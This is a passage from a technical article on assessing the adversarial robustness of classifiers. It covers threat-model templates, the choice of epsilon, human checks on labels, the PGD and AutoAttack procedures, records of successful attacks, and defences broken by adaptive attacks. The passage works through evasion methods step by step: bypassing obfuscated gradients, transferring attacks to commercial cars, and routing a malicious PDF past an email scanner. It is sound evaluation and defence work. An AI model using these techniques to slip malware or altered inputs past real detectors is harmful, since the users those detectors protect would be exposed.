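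Computing time matters most where the attacker can work in private. Against Magika, an attacker who trained more substitute models needed to change fewer bytes. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the number of steps or queries in the attack. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength instead of reporting accuracy at a single strength. A criterion with a fixed limit still uses one point on that curve for its verdict, but the full curve shows whether a slightly different limit would have reversed the verdict.

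The attacker's knowledge of the defence can also change whether a classifier is judged vulnerable. The second spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues built did well against a spammer who was still targeting the first. NIST describes a study that circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who are unaware of the defence. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public except a small secret such as a key.

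They require that the defender be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker not be able to extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn separately for each input can meet both conditions. A trained model's weights are a much weaker candidate, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct them and because Nasr and colleagues' transfer results suggest that retraining the model wouldn't stop many of the attacks developed on the old one.

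### The dispute over realistic attackers

Spring and colleagues distinguish two ways of arriving at a threat model. Machine-learning researchers usually declare one, as cryptographers do, by stating mathematically what the attacker can do. Security practitioners derive theirs from what attackers have done or demonstrably could do. According to Spring and colleagues, the first approach has led researchers to adopt threat models that are easy to analyse but unlikely in practice. Their main example is a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. Computer systems generally let a user either change a file or not, so an attacker who can change it at all has little reason to change it only slightly.

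Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2018. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that people could not detect, and found no compelling case. In their best-known example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. The attacker could design subtle stickers, which takes expertise and may fail, or could knock the sign over, and the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

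Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence of what attackers do. They found no incident that stemmed from gradient computations or from adversarial examples, a term they used in a narrow sense that excludes simpler tricks. They also examined phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain. According to NIST's account of that study, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

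The other real incidents NIST cites also involved methods that don't require access to a model's internals. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

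Other papers extend the criticism. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines supposedly real cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It finds that some of the attacks would not have served a real attacker's purpose, and that some were demonstrations by academics that nobody else had an obvious reason to repeat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see the gradients and the detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query.

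This is good evidence of what attackers commonly do but weaker evidence of what they never do, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed and so never be recorded in a database. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

The sophisticated attack also looks like the sensible choice in at least one case. Nasr and colleagues point out that disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, whereas they found it easier to change a few bytes so that the file was directed away from that scanner. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, having removed the file extension so that the message would not go straight to the PDF scanner, and Gmail delivered it. The demonstration shows that gradients can be useful to someone who wants to send malware, though it doesn't show that criminals have done the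 same.

Defenders of the worst-case attacker also argue that, whatever attackers do today, a classifier that is robust against someone who knows everything about it will remain robust after a leak, after the model is published or against a more skilful opponent. Carlini and colleagues add that worst-case testing is useful even where there is no attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a directed search may find it.

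This argument is sound for verdicts of robust, but a verdict of vulnerable to a strong attacker doesn't carry over to a weaker one, whose success rate can be much lower. Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on road-sign classifiers against four commercial car models, using stickers designed on publicly available models. The original papers had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial systems, the attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against one commercial system, so the attacks are a real threat to some products, though no one has shown that they threaten others.

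A criterion should assume the strongest plausible attacker if it tests whether a classifier is robust, and an attacker with realistic access if it tests whether someone could exploit the classifier now. An assessor can test both and report two verdicts. Testing against the weaker attacker has practical value. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are more common. After the Magika study, Google deployed a defence that forced even a well-resourced attacker without the new weights to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

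### A template

An assessor can state the threat model by filling in the brackets in this sentence:

> The classifier is vulnerable if an attacker with [access] and [knowledge], using at most [queries] and [time and computing], can cause [error] on at least [share] of [original inputs] by making [permitted changes].

The table completes it for two imaginary products. The numbers are placeholders, and the permitted changes would need a fuller definition.

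| To fill in | Road-sign classifier in a car | Malware detector in an email service |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the threat model | Declared, following published experiments | Observed: criminals already send malware by email |
| Access | None to the target; transfer from public models | Query access to labels: the attacker emails files to their own accounts and sees which arrive |
| Knowledge | The general design, including the memory for detected signs; not the weights | The design, training method and defences; not the weights |
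| Queries | None | 1,000 per file, across all accounts, including preparation |
| Time and computing | Two people for a month, with one graphics processor | Two people for a month, with enough computing to train ten substitutes |
| Error | The car passes a stop sign without ever registering it | The detector labels a malicious file harmless |
| Share and original inputs | Half of 100 stop signs that the car registers when unaltered | 5% of 1,000 malicious files that the detector catches when unaltered |
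| Permitted changes | Stickers on the face of the sign | Any change that leaves the file able to open and do its harm |
| Outside the test | Removing or covering the sign | Breaking into the mail server |

The required share is lower for the malware detector because a criminal can send many files and may need only one to get through. The road-sign attacker has no queries because a carmaker's system, unlike an email service, is not open to the public. However, someone who bought the same car could run test drives, and if the assessor considers that plausible, the entry should change to a number of drives. If the email service published its detector, as Google published Magika, the attacker would have full access, and the assessor would have to repeat the test even though the classifier had not changed.

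## Choosing which input changes to allow

The last blank in the template, for the permitted changes, describes the perturbation set. To check a witness, an assessor must be able to tell whether a given input belongs to this set. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the set should also contain only inputs with the same true label as the original. Meeting both requirements at once is hard. For example, a rule about pixel values is easy to check but doesn't account for what the picture shows.

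### Four kinds of perturbation set

| Kind of set | Example of a rule | Easy to test | Hard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ball | No colour value changes by more than 8 steps | Whether an input is in the set; the simple formula also suits searches and proofs | Whether every input in the set keeps its true label |
| Patch | Any change inside one 5-by-5 square of a 32-by-32 image | Whether an input is in the set | All 784 positions of the square; whether the patch hides the object |
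| Physical change | Printed stickers on at most a tenth of a road sign | Whether a person can still read the sign | Every combination of light, distance and angle |
| Change to a working object | Any added code that leaves a program's behaviour the same | Whether one altered program still runs | Whether it behaves the same in all circumstances |

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a much looser rule for images, which permits any transformation that preserves the meaning. A person can check a single witness by looking at it. But no formula describes the whole set of permitted transformations, so it is unclear what a certificate would have to cover.

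Distance balls are a poor fit for physical attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) explains that changes too small to see work less well once the image is printed or filmed, and that the usual remedies require larger changes, which often leave strange visible patterns. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), researchers photographed printed images with a phone and deliberately did not control the light, angle or distance carefully. Even so, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that these prints seem to work only when they are right in front of the camera and conditions vary little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a similar dispute about road signs. One team reported high success rates for posters and stickers in drive-by tests, while others had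 argued that such attacks are no concern because the view from a moving car keeps changing. A criterion for physical changes therefore has to list the viewing conditions and state in how many of them the error must occur.

Programs raise a different problem. A malware detector typically works from a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. An attacker may know which features would fool the detector but still has to build a working program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define the permitted changes to such objects by four constraints:

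- Available transformations: the edits an attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do. Automated tests check this, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.
- Plausibility: the object must look genuine to someone who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to establish.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

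The same constraints describe attacks on other kinds of input. In a PDF attack that Pierazzi and colleagues review, the attackers could add or remove elements of the file, and they ran the result on an isolated machine to confirm that it was still malicious. In a text attack, the attackers could replace characters or words with similar ones, and a user study tested whether the result was plausible.

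Pierazzi and colleagues applied their constraints to about 170,000 Android apps. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that stop the copied code from running, which took minutes per app. Whenever their tools ran without crashing, the altered malware evaded the detector, whether or not it had been hardened against such attacks.

They also prove that an attack on the program is possible only if an attack on its features is possible, and that the converse does not hold. So if a certificate covers every feature list that a permitted program could have, it also covers the programs. But a feature list that fools the detector is not enough to serve as a witness, because it may not match any working program.

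### What 8/255 means and where it came from

With an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become any whole number from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 can become any whole number from 0 to 11. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If they are all between 8 and 247, the perturbation set contains 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780.

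The best argument for a particular epsilon comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which argues that a classifier should ignore any change too small for the sensor or file format to record. For ordinary image files, that means a change of less than one step in pixel value, so the argument supports a much smaller epsilon than those usually used.

An epsilon of 8 seems to have become standard by custom. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gave epsilon on a scale of 0 to 255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with an epsilon of 8 on this scale. They wanted a set of images that look alike to people, but they did not derive the number. Other researchers commonly tested new attacks on the models that Mądry and colleagues released, according to *RobustBench*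 (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a public ranking of robust classifiers. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Croce and colleagues took these limits from earlier papers, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same for every image in the set.

RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under an L2 epsilon of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which exceeds this limit. Changing a single value by 127 steps is within the L2 limit but exceeds the L-infinity limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a classifier can be robust under one limit and vulnerable under the other.

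Researchers have also chosen epsilon by eye. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) puts the threshold at which changes to CIFAR-10 images become visible at 16 steps, and the threshold at which people stop recognising the object at 30. Mądry and colleagues also mention a hard upper limit. An attacker who can change every value by more than half the scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

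*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that an epsilon of 8/255 is unrealistically large because simple detectors can identify the altered images almost perfectly. That is a good reason to use a smaller epsilon if the product includes such a detector, but an easily detected change can still leave the true label intact.

### When a permitted change alters the true label

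A classifier can also err by keeping its label when the correct label changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A classifier that still labels it "3" is robust under the corrupted-instance definition but wrong under the error-region definition.

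They measured how often this can happen on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar-looking digit of another class and used it as a guide for altering the original within epsilon. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

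| L-infinity epsilon (brightness from 0 to 1) | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain these figures. The gap between the columns at 0.4 shows that an automatic search can badly underestimate how many originals have a label-changing image in their perturbation set.

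Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test digits for an epsilon of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate was correct, but it covered altered images that no longer showed the original digit.

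Training a classifier to resist larger changes made this problem worse. Among the images changed by 0.3 that people now labeled differently, an undefended network gave the new label for 33%, while a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 gave it for none.

An epsilon of 0.4 is 102 steps, so these results don't show that 8 steps is too many for a photograph. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested 8 steps on photographs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 73.71% of test images at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, and misclassified the other 2,629 of 10,000.

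Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images on average, and at least 21% lower for each person.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

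If people could correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, which the team did not test, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The classifier would therefore fail a criterion requiring 75% accuracy under attack if the invalid images were included, but pass if they were removed.

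The exact number of invalid images is uncertain, partly because the only human labellers were three researchers on the project. Some of the 727 may also have been hard to recognise from the start. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. The fall in each person's accuracy is better evidence that the attack itself changed what people saw.

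Removing the invalid images is also a mistake, because AutoAttack's version of an image may have lost its true label while another image in the same perturbation set keeps the label and still fools the classifier. When AutoAttack's version is invalid, the original should count as undetermined until someone finds a valid adversarial example or a robustness certificate.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An assessor who checks whether labels are still correct only on images made to fool a weak classifier may therefore set epsilon too high.

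### Why one epsilon does not suit every input

In the earlier example, where the true label of a number changes at 0, an epsilon of 0.15 allows −0.1 to increase to 0.05, which has a different label. It allows −3 to increase only to −2.85, although every number below 0 has the same label. The same epsilon is therefore too large for −0.1 and much smaller than necessary for −3.

With images, the direction of the change matters as well as the starting point. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which was an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Any epsilon large enough to allow that noise therefore also allows the pineapple.

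A better distance measure could reduce this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that removing it completely is as hard as perfect classification. If a measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

### Sets that depend on the input

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximation called projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an input towards known examples of other classes. For each example, it divides the distance the change covers in that example's direction by half the distance from the input to the example. The largest result is the "threat" of the change, and changes directly away from an example count as 0.

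Suppose the original input is at (0, 0) and the only example of another class is at (4, 0), so half the distance between them is 2. The change (1, 3) moves the input 1 unit towards the example, so its threat is 1/2 = 0.5. The change (3, 1) moves it 3 units, so its threat is 3/2 = 1.5. If the threat limit is 1, only the first change is allowed, although both have the same L2 size of about 3.16. If the example were at (8, 0), the second change would have a threat of 3/4 = 0.75 and would also be allowed.

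For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues used 50 training images from each of the 999 classes other than the input's. They measured 30 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity, and compared them with the changes needed to turn one photograph into another of a different class. Many of the corruptions had L-infinity sizes as large as these class changes, so no epsilon could allow most corruptions and exclude the class changes, but a limit on projected displacement could.

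That was a fairly easy test, because each class change replaced the whole photograph. It does not show whether the method would detect subtle changes like those that misled Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers. The method also does not measure movement in any direction for which it has no example. In the toy case, the change (0, 100) has a threat of 0. An assessor should therefore combine projected displacement with another limit.

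Muthukumar and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench under two sets of allowed changes. With only an L-infinity epsilon of 16/255, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 4% to 25%. With an added limit on projected displacement, it ranged from 13% to 32%, and the lowest-scoring classifier rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking another. Some increase is unsurprising, because shrinking the perturbation set cannot lower a classifier's true robust accuracy. The researchers used standard attacks and adjusted the results to fit the new limit. They note that attacks designed for the new set often give lower and more accurate figures.

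### A procedure for choosing the set

None of these methods guarantees that labels stay the same, so a criterion must include a human check. The studies above suggest the following steps.

1. Propose a set before testing the classifier, with a rule that a program or a stated test can apply. List several sizes, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.
2. Make a sample of changed inputs at each size. Include attacks on the most robust classifier available and changes that someone has designed to alter the label. Random noise alone would miss most of the problem.
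3. Ask people outside the project to label the sample. Mix in unaltered inputs, hide the original labels and the classifier's answers, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Decide beforehand how many people must agree. For programs, run the tests of preserved behaviour instead.
4. If labels change, exclude the changed inputs concerned or shrink the set. Exclusion is enough for a verdict of vulnerable. For a verdict of robust, which also covers inputs nobody has looked at, the assessor should shrink the set until the sample shows no label changes.
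5. Report the verdict at every size, along with the results of the human check.

The last step matters because a small difference in epsilon can reverse a verdict. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), a CIFAR-10 classifier with no special defence had an accuracy of 55.6% at 1/255 and 21.2% at 2/255 under the strongest attack tried at each size. If a criterion required at least 50% accuracy, this classifier would fail at 2/255, but the attacks would not have shown that it fails at 1/255.

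The size of the allowed change may not affect a study's main conclusions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports experiments on medical images at 4/255 and repeats them at 8/255 because that value is common for CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained to be robust at the larger size were slightly less accurate, but the main conclusions stayed the same. Readers can see this only because the paper reports results at both sizes.

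The table shows a possible report for an imaginary classifier on 1,000 images that it labels correctly. Under the criterion, the classifier is vulnerable if at least 500 images have valid witnesses, and robust if more than 500 have certificates.

| Epsilon | Images with witnesses | Images with certificates | Labels changed in a human check of 200 altered images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 150 | 620 | 0 | Robust |
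| 4/255 | 340 | 310 | 1 | Undetermined |
| 8/255 | 640 | 40 | 14 | Vulnerable |

People rejected 7% of the altered images they checked at 8/255. If the same share of all 640 witnesses is invalid, about 595 remain, which is still enough for a verdict of vulnerable. The three verdicts are consistent because each larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller ones, so a valid witness at 2/255 is also a witness at 8/255, and a certificate at 8/255 also covers 2/255.

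## Showing vulnerability with an attack

The witnesses in that table would come from attacks, which are programs that search a perturbation set for an input the classifier gets wrong. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, as Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors did. The most popular is projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an input. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true label. PGD then changes the input in small steps that raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues write one step, for the L-infinity distance, as

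x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is the true label and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by α. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.6 and p₃ = 0.8, and the classifier's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by 4p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ − 0.1. This lead is 0.3, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". Epsilon is 0.05 and the step size is 0.03. The loss rises as the lead falls, so PGD darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second.

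| Stage | Pixels | Lead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.20, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.30 |
| After the first step | (0.17, 0.63, 0.77) | 0.09 |
| After the second step, before projection | (0.14, 0.66, 0.74) | −0.12 |
| After projection | (0.15, 0.65, 0.75) | −0.05 |

The second step leaves every pixel 0.06 away from its original value, so the projection reduces each difference to 0.05. The lead is still negative, and the classifier now outputs "dog".

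In this example the best direction is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it changes from point to point, so PGD recalculates the gradient at every step. It can still get stuck where no small step raises the loss, so assessors run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starts on each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

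### What AutoAttack adds

PGD can miss adversarial examples when its step size or loss is poorly chosen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that assessors would not have to tune either.

Its version of PGD starts with a large step size of twice epsilon and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, the first two checkpoints come after 22 and 41 steps. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

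The second change is to the loss. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores 6, 4 and 1, and the first label is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.13. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's answers, but the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer stores it as 0. The gradient is then 0 too, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 classifier with nearly this problem. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided its scores by a constant.

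Their alternative divides the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. In the example this gives −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and multiplying the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it.

AutoAttack runs four attacks. The first two use the improved PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. The classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

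A classifier's measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower the measured figure. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. The drop was more than 10% for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

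### What a witness record contains

An attack's output becomes a witness only after someone has saved it and checked the saved file. Image files usually store pixel values in steps of 1/255. In these steps, the three-pixel original is (51, 153, 204) and PGD's result is (38.25, 165.75, 191.25). Saving the result rounds it to (38, 166, 191), which is 13 steps from the original in every pixel. Since 13/255 is about 0.051 and epsilon is 0.05, the saved image is outside the perturbation set.

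Rounding towards the original instead gives (39, 165, 192), a change of 12 steps. This image is within the limit, and the lead of "cat" is about −0.03, so it is a valid witness. Rounding can also undo the misclassification. If the original lead had been 0.34, PGD would have reduced it to −0.01, but rounding towards the original would have raised it to +0.01, and the classifier would still output "cat".

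A witness record should contain:

- the original and changed inputs, exactly as the classifier receives them, in a format that keeps every value (JPEG compression would alter the pixels);
- the exact version of the classifier, including its weights, preprocessing and threshold;
- the distance between the two saved files, measured after rounding, and the permitted maximum;
- the original's true label, the classifier's label and scores for both files, and the result of any human check that the true label still applies;
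- the attacker's access and number of queries, if the threat model limits them.

A second party can then load the files, measure the distance again and run the classifier. If the misclassification does not recur, the scores can help explain why, since small numerical differences between computers can change the predicted class when the top two scores are nearly equal.

Replaying a witness doesn't require the attack's code, so how the attacker found the input doesn't matter. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to grade AI agents that attack published defences. An agent submits 1,000 changed images, produced by any method, and a program measures the classifier's accuracy on them. Carlini has also published the agents' logs in a table sorted by defence and model, so outsiders can see how each attempt went.

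Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the study that NIST describes. They offered each defence's developers either attack code or adversarial examples to check. One group never replied, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

### Defences that later attacks overturned

All 13 of those defences came from leading conferences, and nearly all of the developers had tested their own defence with attacks designed for it. Earlier failed attacks had also given a false impression of robustness.

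Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The team circumvented six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for attacks. When tested on their own, four of the seven dropped to 0% accuracy under attack.

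One way to hide a gradient is to round every pixel to a few coarse brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is 0 and PGD stays where it started. A larger change, still within the permitted limit, might fool the classifier. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues run the classifier with the rounding but calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong because rounding alters the image a little, but it is accurate enough to guide the search. For defences that transform the input at random, they average the gradient over several random transformations.

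The best of the nine defences was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, and Athalye and colleagues list 47%.

Testing improved after these results. Adaptive attacks are attacks designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that developers used them to test almost no defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the team circumvented all 13 defences it chose, using only techniques that others had already published. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

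Another common fault was using a loss that could be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. Suppose the true label is "cat" and one permitted image gets probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox". A second gets 0.45 for "cat", 0.50 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The first has the higher cross-entropy because "cat" is less probable, but only the second is misclassified. Even a search that found the maximum cross-entropy could therefore miss the error. A loss that subtracts the score for "cat" from the highest other score avoids this, because it is positive exactly when the classifier's label is wrong.

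Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It names adversarial training as an exception, though the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects only against the kinds of change used in training.

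*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that read pictures of web-shop pages. Compression kept accuracy at 40.0% under an attack that was not designed for the defence, but an attack designed to get through it cut accuracy to 8.3%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drop is much too large to be due to chance.

### Checking whether an attack works

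An assessor whose attack fails needs to know whether the classifier resisted it or the attack malfunctioned. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a malfunction:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attacker with query access succeeds more often than one with full access (hardness inversion).
- The success rate stays below 100% even when epsilon is unlimited.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
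- A much larger epsilon does not raise the success rate.

The loss during the search can also indicate whether the attack is working properly. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, it rose steadily and then levelled off. A loss that never rises suggests the gradient is useless, while one that is still rising at the last step suggests the attack needs more steps.

Any of these signs is good evidence that the attack needs repair, but their absence does not show that the attack works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise to the network and concluded that the list misses some cases of hidden gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had warned it might.

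*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test of whether an attack is strong enough. The classifier is modified slightly so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example within epsilon, and the same attack is run on the modified classifier. An attack that cannot find these planted examples is too weak to support any conclusion about the original classifier. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences would have failed this test, while the stronger attacks that broke those defences pass it. Passing is still only limited evidence that an attack is strong enough, because the original classifier's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

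Some attacks fail because of programming mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six indicators that software can calculate from a record of the search. One detects when an attack found a misclassified image during the search but returned a later, correctly classified one. The misclassified image is already a witness, so the assessor only needs to save it instead.

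*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results are particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation details. AttackBench, a 2024 comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, found bugs that kept many of them from finding better solutions or even from running. A criterion that requires "PGD" should therefore specify the software version and the settings.

Assessors can automate part of this work. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a testing program that looks for hidden gradients before the main attacks. One of its checks compares the results of full-access and query-access attacks, with a threshold of 0.15 for the difference.

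In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the improved PGD reduced the accuracy of a set of new CIFAR-10 classifiers to about 50%, and the rest of AutoAttack found no further errors. The paper describes this result as consistent with unhidden gradients. That is reasonable because one of the other attacks uses no gradients, but all four standard attacks could still miss adversarial examples that an adaptive attack would find.

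### Current robust accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the RobustBench results for 186 classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained. The table gives the averages, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Images and permitted change | Classifiers | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
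| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels instead of 10.

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier under the L-infinity limit has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. AutoAttack therefore found adversarial examples for about 18% of all test images, or roughly a fifth of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The rewritten CERT/CC statement requires half, which is far more. Without certificates for the remaining images, the statement is undetermined for this classifier.

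The best figure has risen considerably since Mądry and colleagues' 46%, but the newest classifiers in Bunzel's collection date from 2024. Sources also disagree about which classifier leads. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month earlier, ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues first. A report that cites a ranking should include the access date.

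*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also shows that using less compute for a test makes a classifier look more robust. The paper left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and used a quarter of the test images, and its robust accuracy figures were about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's. Such a difference rarely matters, but it could change the result for a classifier close to the threshold.

### AI agents as attackers

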